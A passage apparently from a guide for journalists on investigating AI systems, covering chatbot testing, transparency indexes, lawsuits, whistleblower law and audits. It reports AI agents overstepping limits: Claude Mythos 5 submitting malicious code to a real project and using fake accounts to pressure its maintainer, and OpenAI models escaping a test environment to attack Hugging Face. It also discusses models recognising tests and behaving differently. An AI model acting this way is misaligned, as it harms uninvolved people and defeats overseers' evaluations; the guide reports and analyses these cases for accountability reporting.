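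Each assistant answered about 680 questions, which would be enough to tell 10 percent from 15 percent if the answers were independent. They weren't fully independent, because the broadcasters asked the same 30 questions in different languages. The prompts also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which most people wouldn't ask for, and the broadcasters temporarily removed technical blocks that kept some assistants off their sites. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring any of the four, but they still had an interest in the result because they were judging how AI companies used their employers' work.

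The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent. With 362 and 237 answers, chance could explain a fall of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because the first test used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which chatbots handle badly.

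Reuters asked the four companies for comment, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. By the time the study came out in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free ChatGPT. The 45 percent figure describes products from the middle of 2025, but the broadcasters were still citing it in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

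More recent tests have looked for subtler faults. Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, which can make a conspiracy theory look respectable. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Information Map* (2026) examines which sources ten AI systems show to people who ask about Hungarian politics. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports a fault that readers can check by following the links the chatbots cite.

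### What can spoil a test

Some of the variation between answers is deliberate, because the model usually picks at random among the more likely next tokens. Someone using the developer interface, which lets programs send queries directly to a model, can often set the "temperature" to zero so that the model picks the most likely token. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that even this doesn't guarantee identical answers.

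Companies also change their models without telling users. The Markup suspected this when its answers about rent differed from the lawyer's. If the reporter asked all her fluent questions on Monday and all the broken ones on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like discrimination. She can avoid this by alternating between the two kinds of question.

Most chatbots also receive instructions that users can't see, for example to discuss only city business. New York's chatbot combined Microsoft's AI service with the city's own web pages and settings. The reporters could show that the product failed, but not which part caused the failure. The same model might have answered correctly in another product.

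Testers can send thousands of queries through the developer interface, but it may leave out an app's instructions, web search and filters. Michael Keller had the same trouble when his first results on iPhone spelling didn't match what an actual phone did. Testers should use whatever the people in the story use. It made sense for Bloomberg to use the developer interface because companies build recruiting tools on it, and the broadcasters were right to use the free apps.

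Apps may also remember their users, so a reporter who has spent a week asking about bias may get different answers than a new user would. In one example from OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the chatbot greets Jack and Jill by name in slightly different words. The company reports that less than 1 percent of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. Opening a new conversation doesn't necessarily clear what the app has stored, so it is better to switch the memory off or use a new account.

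To protect users' privacy, OpenAI had another model, GPT-4o, analyse the answers to millions of real requests. Reporters with a few thousand answers may also want a model to score them, to save time. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 2 percent of the time, and the scoring model catches every error but also marks 5 percent of the correct answers as wrong. The chatbot will appear to be wrong about 7 percent of the time, and most of those apparent errors will be the scoring model's mistakes. A person should therefore score a random sample without seeing the model's scores, and the story should report how often the two agreed.

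A small trial run will expose many of these problems. Leon Yin, who worked on Bloomberg's test, says in GIJN's *Unlocking the Secrets of Algorithms* that he starts with the smallest analysis that could show a pattern, and drops a story if too much remains uncertain. He also publishes his data and methods, partly to show readers that he hasn't picked only the results that suit him.

### When a model recognises the test

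A test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. When a request had contained one application under four different names, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. The models had also ranked all four candidates equally every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the equal ranks may be a sensible response to equal candidates rather than a sign of a hidden preference.

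When the researchers then disguised the test by varying the candidates' qualifications, the models described it as a bias test only 2 percent of the time. When the researchers instead offered a list of possible purposes, the models chose that description 70 percent of the time, but they also chose it for 74 percent of similar requests that contained no comparison between groups. The list evidently suggested the answer, so claims that a model "knew" it was being tested depend heavily on how someone asked it.

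A far more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. That is 21 percent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could be from about 11 to 35 percent.

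A reporter can't find out what an AI agent will do by asking it. Mythos 5, for example, had described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation without internet access and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed when they let it continue the task. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models they compared also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

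Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, didn't attack in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its conduct. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In separate tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that all of them could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. That doesn't prove that they make the distinction without being asked, or that making it changes their behaviour.

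A model's ability to recognise tests weakens good results more than bad ones. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it behaves well in 300 trials, only about 30 of them are evidence of how it behaves in real use, where its failure rate could be as high as 10 percent instead of 1. A company may dismiss a bad result by saying that its model misbehaved only because it recognised a simulation, but Mythos 5 mistook real people for part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

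Whether a chatbot recognises a test matters less when testers are checking what information it has. If it doesn't have the current minimum wage, recognising the test won't help it supply the figure. To check a chatbot's conduct, such as whether it flatters users or treats them unequally, testers should use messages that real people might send and avoid long runs of nearly identical ones.

### Simulated accounts and donated data

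A tester can start a new conversation with a chatbot, but a social media feed depends on weeks of earlier behaviour. Testers can study a feed by creating accounts and giving each a set of habits. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* ran more than 100 automated TikTok accounts, each with assigned interests. It found that the app could work out an interest from little more than how long the account lingered on a video. After one account lingered on sad videos, the app soon showed it little else. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than bots.

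The alternative is to ask real people for their data, as the New York University researchers did with Facebook advertising and OpenSCHUFA did with credit reports. Donated data show what people saw, but not whether the system or their own choices determined it. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and their records can reveal information about friends who never agreed to take part.

The two methods can give different results. Northeastern University's *Data Journalism in Dark Times* summarises work by Homa Hosseinmardi on whether YouTube leads people to extreme political videos. Her team compared bots that copied real users' viewing with "counterfactual bots" that chose videos by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first recommendation. The bots that followed recommendations drifted towards the political centre. Real users who searched and navigated for themselves watched more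 partisan material than those who relied on recommendations, and a small group watched a lot of far-right video.

The rule-following bots measure what YouTube recommends to a user who makes no choices, while real users' histories show the combined result of recommendations, searches and links from other sites. Someone with only the histories might therefore have blamed the recommendations for what that group watched, and someone with only the bots might have missed the group altogether.

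Reporters can combine donated data with their own tests for chatbots too, since many chatbots let users download their past conversations. Suppose women who donated their chats had received lower salary suggestions than men. The women may have asked about different jobs, so this alone wouldn't prove that the chatbot treats women worse. To check, the reporter could remove the personal details from the donated questions and ask each one from fresh accounts, once as a woman and once as a man.

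## How does the public learn what happens inside AI companies?

Questioning the benefits chatbot, even repeatedly, is not a reliable way for a reporter to learn what the company trained the model on, what went wrong in tests or what the company plans to release next. That information reaches the public by several routes, and different people or organizations control each one.

| Route | What it can reveal | Who decides what comes out |
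|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Test results, known risks, the company's account of an incident | The company |
| Outside evaluators | A second reading of the company's models or records | The evaluators, within terms the company accepts |
| Organisations that a model has harmed | What happened on their own systems | Those organisations |
| Lawsuits | Internal documents, training data, chat logs | The judge, who may keep them from the public |
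| Staff and leaks | Anything an employee has seen | The source, at some legal risk, and the newsroom |
| Disclosure laws | Whatever the law lists | Legislators, and the officials who receive the reports |

### What companies choose to publish

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a report on its tests and known risks, but sometimes the report comes late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter.

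The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose. ("Foundation model" roughly means a general-purpose model.) For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions worth one point each. Thirty-four questions concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies wrote reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

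The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a high one.

The average score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the 2025 average isn't directly comparable because the researchers rewrote the test. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and several became stricter. The researchers also added four companies that scored poorly. Without them, the average would have been about 49. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) offers better evidence that companies became more secretive. It reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before.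 AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, earning on average 15 percent of the points for its basic properties, such as size and languages. They earned 25 percent for how people use their models, 26 percent for computing power and 29 percent for the models' impact. Ten of the 13 gave no information about the energy, carbon or water that building their models took. Companies that released their models' weights weren't necessarily open about other things. Three of them, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 points.

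No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model. A model trained on the test questions may score well through memorization, so a reporter who quotes a company's score usually can't tell how much of it reflects ability.

The index scores companies on what they disclose, so IBM's 95 doesn't mean that it behaves well or that its models are safe. The scores describe the companies' main models as of May 2025. The index's questions will probably stay useful for longer, because a reporter can use them to see what a company left out and whether a rival answered the same question. For example, only IBM named the sources of the data it licensed, which makes it harder for other companies to claim that it can't be done.

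### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, during a hacking test, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The public first heard about it from Hugging Face, which disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face later published a technical account, but it had evidence only from its own systems.

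On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), describes the terms of access in unusual detail.

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. After the investigators pointed out gaps in what they had received, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts (records of what individual AI agents wrote and did), which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss anything the searcher didn't think to look for. For the third visit, OpenAI added a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader rule. To check for gaps, the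 investigators took 100 random messages that agents had sent each other and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal what they did. Six resembled questions METR had publicly proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. The investigators agreed not to assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had investigated and responded. OpenAI had said publicly that related activity began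 in May and continued after 13 July, but the investigation did not cover activity outside the agreed dates.

The investigators could not run the main unreleased model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but they couldn't put it back in the same situation with one detail changed, which the UK AI Security Institute was able to do with Claude Mythos 5.

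The volume of material was also a problem, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading at normal speed would need 100 hours for each transcript and about 65 working years for all of them. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, mainly running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models worth roughly $400,000. METR describes the AI analysts as much less reliable than human researchers and difficult to check. One failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive, and a second that reviewed the case suggested the first might have overstated the concern. METR had no specific evidence that either had done this deliberately.

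OpenAI let the investigators describe the general terms of their work but could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented on it. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

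METR calls the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own inquiry, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their questions. But METR admits in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

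Critics reply that nobody would call such an inquiry independent in another industry. The team was tiny, OpenAI chose the period and could edit the result, and METR's next invitation depends on the company's goodwill. They also say OpenAI gets good publicity from an "independent" report without the scrutiny that the word implies. One critic cites as a model the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. That critic still thought the METR team had done a great job with what they had.

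The critics are right about the word "independent", but the report was still worth having. Much of it is unflattering to OpenAI, so the company is unlikely to have dictated the findings, and METR disclosed the report's limits so that readers can judge them. METR's report doesn't establish whether OpenAI should have noticed the attack sooner. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. METR had not seen that report in advance, and checking it was out of scope, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account on this point.

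### Asking other scientists

When a company announces a scientific discovery, outside scientists may be able to judge it without access to the company. In September 2026 Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Reporters took the claim to biologists. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

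This raised the possibility that Claude had picked up the idea from the team's conversations. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (*The New York Times*, 2026). Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

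Reporters can divide a claim like this into parts that different people can check. Biologists can test what the enzymes do, which was still unknown in early October. Dated drafts and messages could show whether the Copenhagen team had the finding first. Mestre has an obvious interest in who gets the credit, so a reporter would also want the opinion of biologists who have no stake in it. Outsiders are least able to check how much of the work Claude did on its own, which is usually what a headline that "AI discovered" something depends on. They would need to read the agents' logs and the instructions people gave them, and Anthropic holds those.

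### What staff may tell outsiders

Employees and accidental disclosures can fill some of these gaps. In 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year. Executives had told the staff but not the public. In March 2026 *Fortune* learned of Claude Mythos, then unreleased, from a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store.

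Staff at AI companies normally sign confidentiality agreements. *Vox* revealed in 2024 that OpenAI had also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that they risked losing their vested shares if they refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story and released former employees from the promise, but they still had to keep the company's secrets.

Whistleblower laws override such agreements only in certain cases. California's general law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this law doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to look for dangerous faults in their models, or reports of dangers that break no law.

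The state's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, partly closes the second gap. It protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that the law covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a problem may have no protection. Winshell's (2025) *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* attributes the narrow wording to late amendments.

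Both laws protect reports to officials or to certain people inside the company, but neither is written to cover conversations with journalists. The EU's whistleblower directive is more useful to the press because it can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act or when the danger is imminent.

A dispute at OpenAI shows that it can be unclear what staff may share, even when their work involves outsiders. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

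The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break an information policy while raising a real concern. An outsider would need to see the policy and the messages to judge. California's laws probably would not protect a conversation with METR, which is neither a government agency nor part of the company. Whoever is right, the case affects outside scrutiny, because investigators like METR's team depend on employees who feel free to answer questions.

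### What lawsuits bring out

A court can order a company to hand over information it would never publish, even if the company claims it as a trade secret. Some of this information concerns training data, which companies were most secretive about, according to the transparency index. A 2025 ruling in a suit by authors against Anthropic revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made public the testimony of Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had written the board a 52-page memo about the conduct of the chief executive, Sam Altman.

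The chat logs in the news publishers' copyright suit are a different kind of evidence, because they record what ordinary people asked ChatGPT and what it answered. *The New York Times* had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, and OpenAI had accused the newspaper of using deceptive prompts to get that result. Like a screenshot, the newspaper's examples proved that this could happen but not how often, so the publishers wanted a large sample of real conversations.

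The publishers suing OpenAI first asked for 120 million user conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million. It later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved their work. In November 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. Conversations that didn't reproduce any articles were relevant too, because they could bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. He acknowledged the users' privacy interests but noted that they had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

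Twenty million conversations are enough to measure rare events. If ChatGPT reproduced a news article in one conversation in 100,000, the sample would contain about 200 cases. But the publishers' lawyers and experts received the logs under a protective order, so the newspapers' reporters can't search them for stories. The public will learn what the logs contain only if the parties describe them in open court or in unsealed filings, and a settlement could prevent that.

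### What the law requires companies to disclose

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required disclosures from companies that train the most advanced models, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, describes the idea behind it: the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. (Contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the disclosures.)

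The EU has had its own rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. Both systems require companies to give some information to the public and some only to officials.

| | What the public can read | What goes to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | The company's safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from models in internal use |
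| EU (AI Act) | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful models |

A reporter can't get the documents listed for California in the right-hand column through a records request, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows. CalMatters (2025) reports that officials may share the incident reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with parts blacked out. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary without company names. SB 53 doesn't apply to the systems governments use to score people, according to CalMatters, so it wouldn't help Ana.

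The incident rule didn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, an early test of the rule. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, quotes a state official who said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The rule mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer, but only outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's models were being evaluated at the time. The public therefore learned about the attack from Hugging Face, OpenAI and the investigators OpenAI let in. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

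The public half of SB 53 has been more useful to outsiders, because a large company must follow the safety framework it publishes. Anyone can compare what the company promised with what it does. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this in September 2026 and concluded that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing new models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Noticing that a document is missing takes patience but no training in machine learning. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and O'Melveny, a law firm, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

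Europe's training-data summary covers the subject on which companies are most secretive. Under the official template, a large company must list the main datasets it used and the 10 percent of internet domains from which it collected the most content. A newspaper can check whether its website is listed, but not which articles the company took or whether the list is accurate. Companies send incident reports to the European Commission's AI Office. Those that signed a voluntary code of practice also send it detailed safety reports, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

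Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors". Some secrecy is reasonable, for example about a security flaw that a company hasn't fixed yet. But if officials receive a private report and do nothing, a journalist may never know to ask about it.

### The auditors promised for December

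Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before it passed. Companies may now undergo voluntary audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

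It is too early to know how much the public will see. In financial auditing, investors can read the auditor's signed opinion but not the working papers behind it. A similar opinion on an AI company would be somewhat useful if it named the standard used, the models examined and anything the company refused to show the auditor. A company could meet the December deadline without agreeing to publish any of this. Reporters can ask each of the six companies now whether its auditor will be free to publish, and whether the company can edit the findings first.

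## What can make up for a lack of technical expertise?

Suppose a court orders the benefits office to hand over its model, its code and two years of decisions. Ana's lawyer still needs someone who can run the model, money to pay that person, a suitable computer, enough time before the hearing and a way to check the results. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) warns that many people affected by AI lack such resources, so a right to an explanation or a remedy may be of little use to them.

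### What public defenders run short of

US public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, often face this problem. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 13 of them and four people who help them with technology. The interviews, held between December 2022 and August 2023, covered software that produces leads or evidence against defendants, such as facial recognition, gunshot detection and DNA analysis. Defenders were already short of time. In a national survey the paper cites, almost three-quarters of county offices exceeded the recommended limit of 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours per lawyer per year.

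Some lawyers didn't know that software had been used in their case. A traditional DNA report gives the chance that a random person would match the sample. A program such as TrueAllele compares how well two explanations fit a mixed sample. Both reports may contain a number in the billions, and a lawyer who can't tell them apart won't think to challenge the software. Other lawyers believed that the police had hidden a facial recognition search by mentioning only the eyewitness who later picked out the suspect's photo. Even when the police admit to a search, they may call it a lead rather than evidence, and the defence then usually can't get a hearing on the search's reliability.

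The workarounds had drawbacks. Defenders could ask the forensic lab to run its DNA software again under a different assumption, such as that a relative of the defendant had also contributed to the sample. But some labs told the prosecutors about such requests and asked their permission, which revealed the defence's strategy. Outside experts were scarce. Many worked for the software companies or the government, and the best independent ones had too many requests. In one jurisdiction the court paid experts only at the end of a case. One company's confidentiality agreement, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's consent.

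A lawyer whose office had its own experts said the difference they made was "night and day", because the experts could comment on a strategy almost at once. Several offices also had a lawyer who knew enough about the technology to translate between colleagues and analysts. At least one of these lawyers did this on top of their normal job, and most offices can't afford such posts.

When defenders came close to a serious challenge, prosecutors sometimes withdrew the software evidence or offered a better plea deal, and the defenders could lose their chance to learn about the program. A lawyer must put the client first and often has to accept the deal, but the next defendant's lawyer then has to start over. Jin and Salehi didn't interview prosecutors, labs or software companies, so the study can't establish why prosecutors did this.

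### What reporting guides teach

A reporter is freer than a defence lawyer to choose a question that doesn't require technical skill. GIJN's *AI Accountability Reporting Guide*, written with the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism, divides the subject into data, computing power, models and applications. A story about data can focus on the people who label it for low pay, and a story about computing power can start with a data centre's electricity use. For a story about an application, a *Guardian* reporter found an asylum seeker who had spent six months in a US detention centre, unable to communicate properly because a translation app kept mistranslating him.

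The Pulitzer Center has trained more than 3,000 journalists, editors and civil society members since 2024. Its course covers spreadsheets, records requests and ways to approach sources inside technology companies. GIJN's *Holding the Power of Big Tech Accountable* recommends asking public agencies first for contracts, impact assessments and user manuals, and only later for data or code. This order suits beginners because they can read a contract, and it may name the technical documents to request next.

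People who use a system can sometimes provide information sooner than a records request. Slides from Dataharvest (2024), a conference for investigative journalists, describe how reporters in Spain investigated a set of algorithms that predicted which workers on sick leave were ready to return. The reporters had an inside source in April 2022, and the press office sent a four-line answer in May. The reporters filed a records request in September and meanwhile searched LinkedIn for doctors who might know the system. Medical inspectors who received the scores became a valuable source, and the official response arrived in December.

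Pablo Jiménez Arandia, a Spanish journalist, barely knew what an algorithm was when he began covering the subject in 2020. He passes technical documents to data reporters or specialists he trusts, and finds affected people through charities, unions and law firms. For a story on RisCanvi, a risk score used in Catalan prisons, his team reconstructed how the formula worked, and an association of prisoners' relatives introduced him to Jesús, whom the system had scored. Jesús's case made the story easier to follow, but the evidence of a pattern had to come from the formula.

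### Food rations in India

An investigation in India shows how much reporters can establish without access to the model. Since July 2025, pregnant women and nursing mothers there have had to pass a facial scan to collect rations from a nutrition programme that serves 47.3 million people. A childcare centre worker takes the woman's picture with a phone app, which compares it with an identity photo that may be years old. When the rule took effect, Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women's nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reported the workers' warnings about missed rations.

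Hera Rizwan of the news outlet Decode first reported on women in Delhi whom the app had failed to recognise because their faces had changed or the camera or light was poor. Rizwan told the Pulitzer Center that a grant then paid for reporting in Bihar, Jharkhand and Karnataka. One worker said that officials cut funds if the number of successful scans fell. Another said that twelve children at her centre had disappeared from the app, although they still came for food.

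This is enough to show that the system refused food to people who were entitled to it. The reporting also uncovered the pressure on staff, which no analysis of the facial recognition model could have revealed. Rizwan looked into how the technology worked, but the main evidence came from women and childcare workers.

The size of the problem is harder to establish this way. Decode reported that nearly half of the eligible people were not receiving rations by the end of 2025. Some may have missed out for other reasons, such as a lack of supplies, and a reporter would need the figure from before July to see what the scans changed. Records of failed scans would help. Without them, a reporter could spend a few mornings at a dozen centres and count how many women try the scan, how many fail and how many leave with food anyway.

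### Borrowing expertise

Other questions require analysing the system, which researchers can help journalists do. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), which reviewed 44 studies of AI in investigative journalism, describes a partnership between Dutch researchers and the magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer*. The researchers set up fake TikTok accounts and used an AI model that can interpret images to operate them. TikTok identified the accounts' interests within seconds and began showing more eating-disorder content within minutes. The magazine's reporters didn't have to build the accounts themselves, but they had to understand what such a test can prove.

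Partnerships with technical staff can fail because of communication and scheduling problems. CNTI cites interviews at 25 Dutch news organisations, which found that reporters lacked the words to explain what they needed, while IT staff assumed reporters knew more than they did and planned their own work months ahead. The suggested remedy is someone who understands both sides, much like the lawyers in public defenders' offices who explain technical material to their colleagues.

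Academics are also slow by a newsroom's standards. *Truth-Seeking as Collaborative Work* (McClure Haughey, 2025) studied an online helpdesk that connected 437 journalists with 96 experts during the 2024 US election. The helpdesk wasn't specific to AI, but experts on a similar service could tell a reporter in an hour whether a vendor's accuracy figure means anything, though they couldn't spend three months examining a model. For that, a small newsroom is better off approaching a specialist such as Lighthouse Reports, which will probably want a system that matters beyond one town.

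Lawyers and advocates have begun to keep a record of what they learn, which would reduce the waste that Jin and Salehi describe. The non-profit Upturn and two legal organisations run the *Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub*, which collects tools and case studies on benefits software. The group's members helped keep a faulty algorithm out of use in Missouri and stop one in Arkansas. Some advocacy groups now employ their own technologists, whose work Chambers (2025) examines in *Beyond Big Tech*. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* found that intermediaries helped applicants for public services write effective appeals and get officials to respond, but many applicants, especially in the US, didn't know whom to call. Adding a phone number to Ana's letter might therefore help her more than another toolkit.

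### Experts and coverage that depend on companies

Specialists who know a commercial system well have often worked for its maker, received money from it or signed an agreement to get access. They may still be right, and some do criticise the company. METR's investigation of OpenAI produced unflattering findings even though METR relied on the company for access. But a reporter should ask who pays the expert, what they have signed, whether the company can edit their conclusions and what they would lose by criticising it. A judgement that the company acted responsibly needs a second opinion from someone without such ties, because it is harder to check than a statement about what the logs contain.

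Newsrooms can become dependent on companies without hiring anyone. For *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford's Reuters Institute analysed eight months of British AI coverage. Nearly 60 percent of the articles centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, so the proportions may well have changed, but the complaint persists. At a GIJN meeting in November 2025, journalists and researchers from nearly 50 countries discussed how hype and novelty still drive much AI reporting.

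Low confidence with numbers makes this worse. *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (Cifliku and Heuer, 2026) cites research in which journalists often received ready-made figures from press releases or academic studies and rarely evaluated the statistics themselves. A company that announces "95 percent accuracy" benefits from this habit. Even without knowing statistics, a reporter can ask what the 95 percent is a percentage of, and call someone outside the company before publishing the answer.

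### AI models as assistants

A current chatbot can do much of the technical work that used to require a technical colleague. It can write and run a program that matches risk scores to court records, explain what a regression does, or find every clause in a pile of contracts that limits what the customer may disclose. Many reporters don't use chatbots this way yet. The 21 German local journalists Cifliku and Heuer interviewed used AI mainly to help with text and seldom to process data.

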